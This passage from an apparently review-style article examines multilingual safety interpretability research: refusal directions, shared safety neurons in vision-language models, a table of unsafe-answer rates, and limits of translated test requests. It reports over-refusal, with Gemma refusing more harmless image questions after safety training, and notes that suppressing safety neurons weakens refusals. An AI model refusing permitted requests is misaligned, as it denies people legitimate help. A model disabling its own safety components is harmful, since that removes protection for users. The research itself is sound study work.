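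However, Wang and colleagues measured something different. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, while the SAE features distinguish harmful answers from safe answers to risky questions. If recognizing harm and writing a refusal are separate steps, as *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggests, languages could share the first more than the second. Five features per set may also miss much of what English shares with other languages.

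### Safety neurons for images and text

The danger in a harmful request to a vision-language assistant can lie mainly in the picture or mainly in the words. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that matter for refusals in both cases and that English shares with at least one other language. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they studied feed-forward neurons. Suppressing the shared neurons weakened refusals much more than suppressing random ones and had little effect on general ability.

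They trained only these neurons, about 0.03 percent of the parameters, on English safety examples. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers across ten languages, with image risks before the slash and text risks after it.

| Part of the model trained | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 / 29.3 | 23.6 / 16.2 | 30.7 / 19.6 |
| Random neurons | 17.7 / 14.5 | 12.4 / 9.0 | 19.3 / 12.4 |
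| Shared safety neurons | 4.9 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 10.0 / 6.9 |
| Whole model | 8.1 / 6.9 | 13.5 / 7.1 | 17.7 / 9.3 |

Training the shared neurons works best throughout, but training random neurons again achieves 49 to 63 percent of the improvement. Training on English examples alone doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Gemma 2's safety units, the share of harmful answers on MultiJail rose from 10.9 to 23.5 percent.

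Shi and colleagues also tested Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, which they had not used to find or train the neurons. In Qwen3-VL, unsafe answers in these languages fell from 35.2 to 13.0 percent for image risks and from 21.3 to 8.5 percent for text risks. None of the four has as little data as Yoruba or Bashkir. In Bengali, the rate fell only from 0.32 percent to zero, though the paper cites the zero as a sign of strong transfer to languages with little data.

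Some of Gemma's improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Gemma refused 4 of 218 harmless questions about images before training and 20 afterwards. Training the whole model had a similar effect, with 19 refusals. Qwen3-VL went from 15 refusals to 14, so a general increase in refusals can't explain its lower rate of unsafe answers.

The results don't show that the neurons recognize dangerous content in both pictures and words, because a neuron that only helps to write refusals would also matter for both kinds of risk. Researchers could distinguish the two roles by measuring the neurons' activations on the image tokens, before the model begins its answer.

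### Translated requests

Nearly all this evidence comes from translated requests. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation keeps the meaning constant, so differences in topic or length don't distort the comparison. They also focus on harms that most cultures recognize, such as making weapons. But translation can make languages look more alike than they are in ordinary use. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) paired literal translations with culturally localized requests in four African languages and found that the supposedly universal refusal direction breaks down on the localized ones.

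Translations can also share words. One of Ivanova's requests mentions heroin, and the Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik versions all use forms of the same word in Cyrillic. A unit that responds to fragments of that word would look like a safety unit shared by the three languages.

Poor translation can instead hide sharing. If an error makes a request harmless or unintelligible, the model's failure to refuse it looks like weak safety even though no refusal was needed. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations and was least confident in the Bashkir ones, so translation errors may explain some of the weak results in Bashkir. Native speakers could write their own requests and rate how harmful they are, so researchers could compare equally harmful requests without relying on translation.
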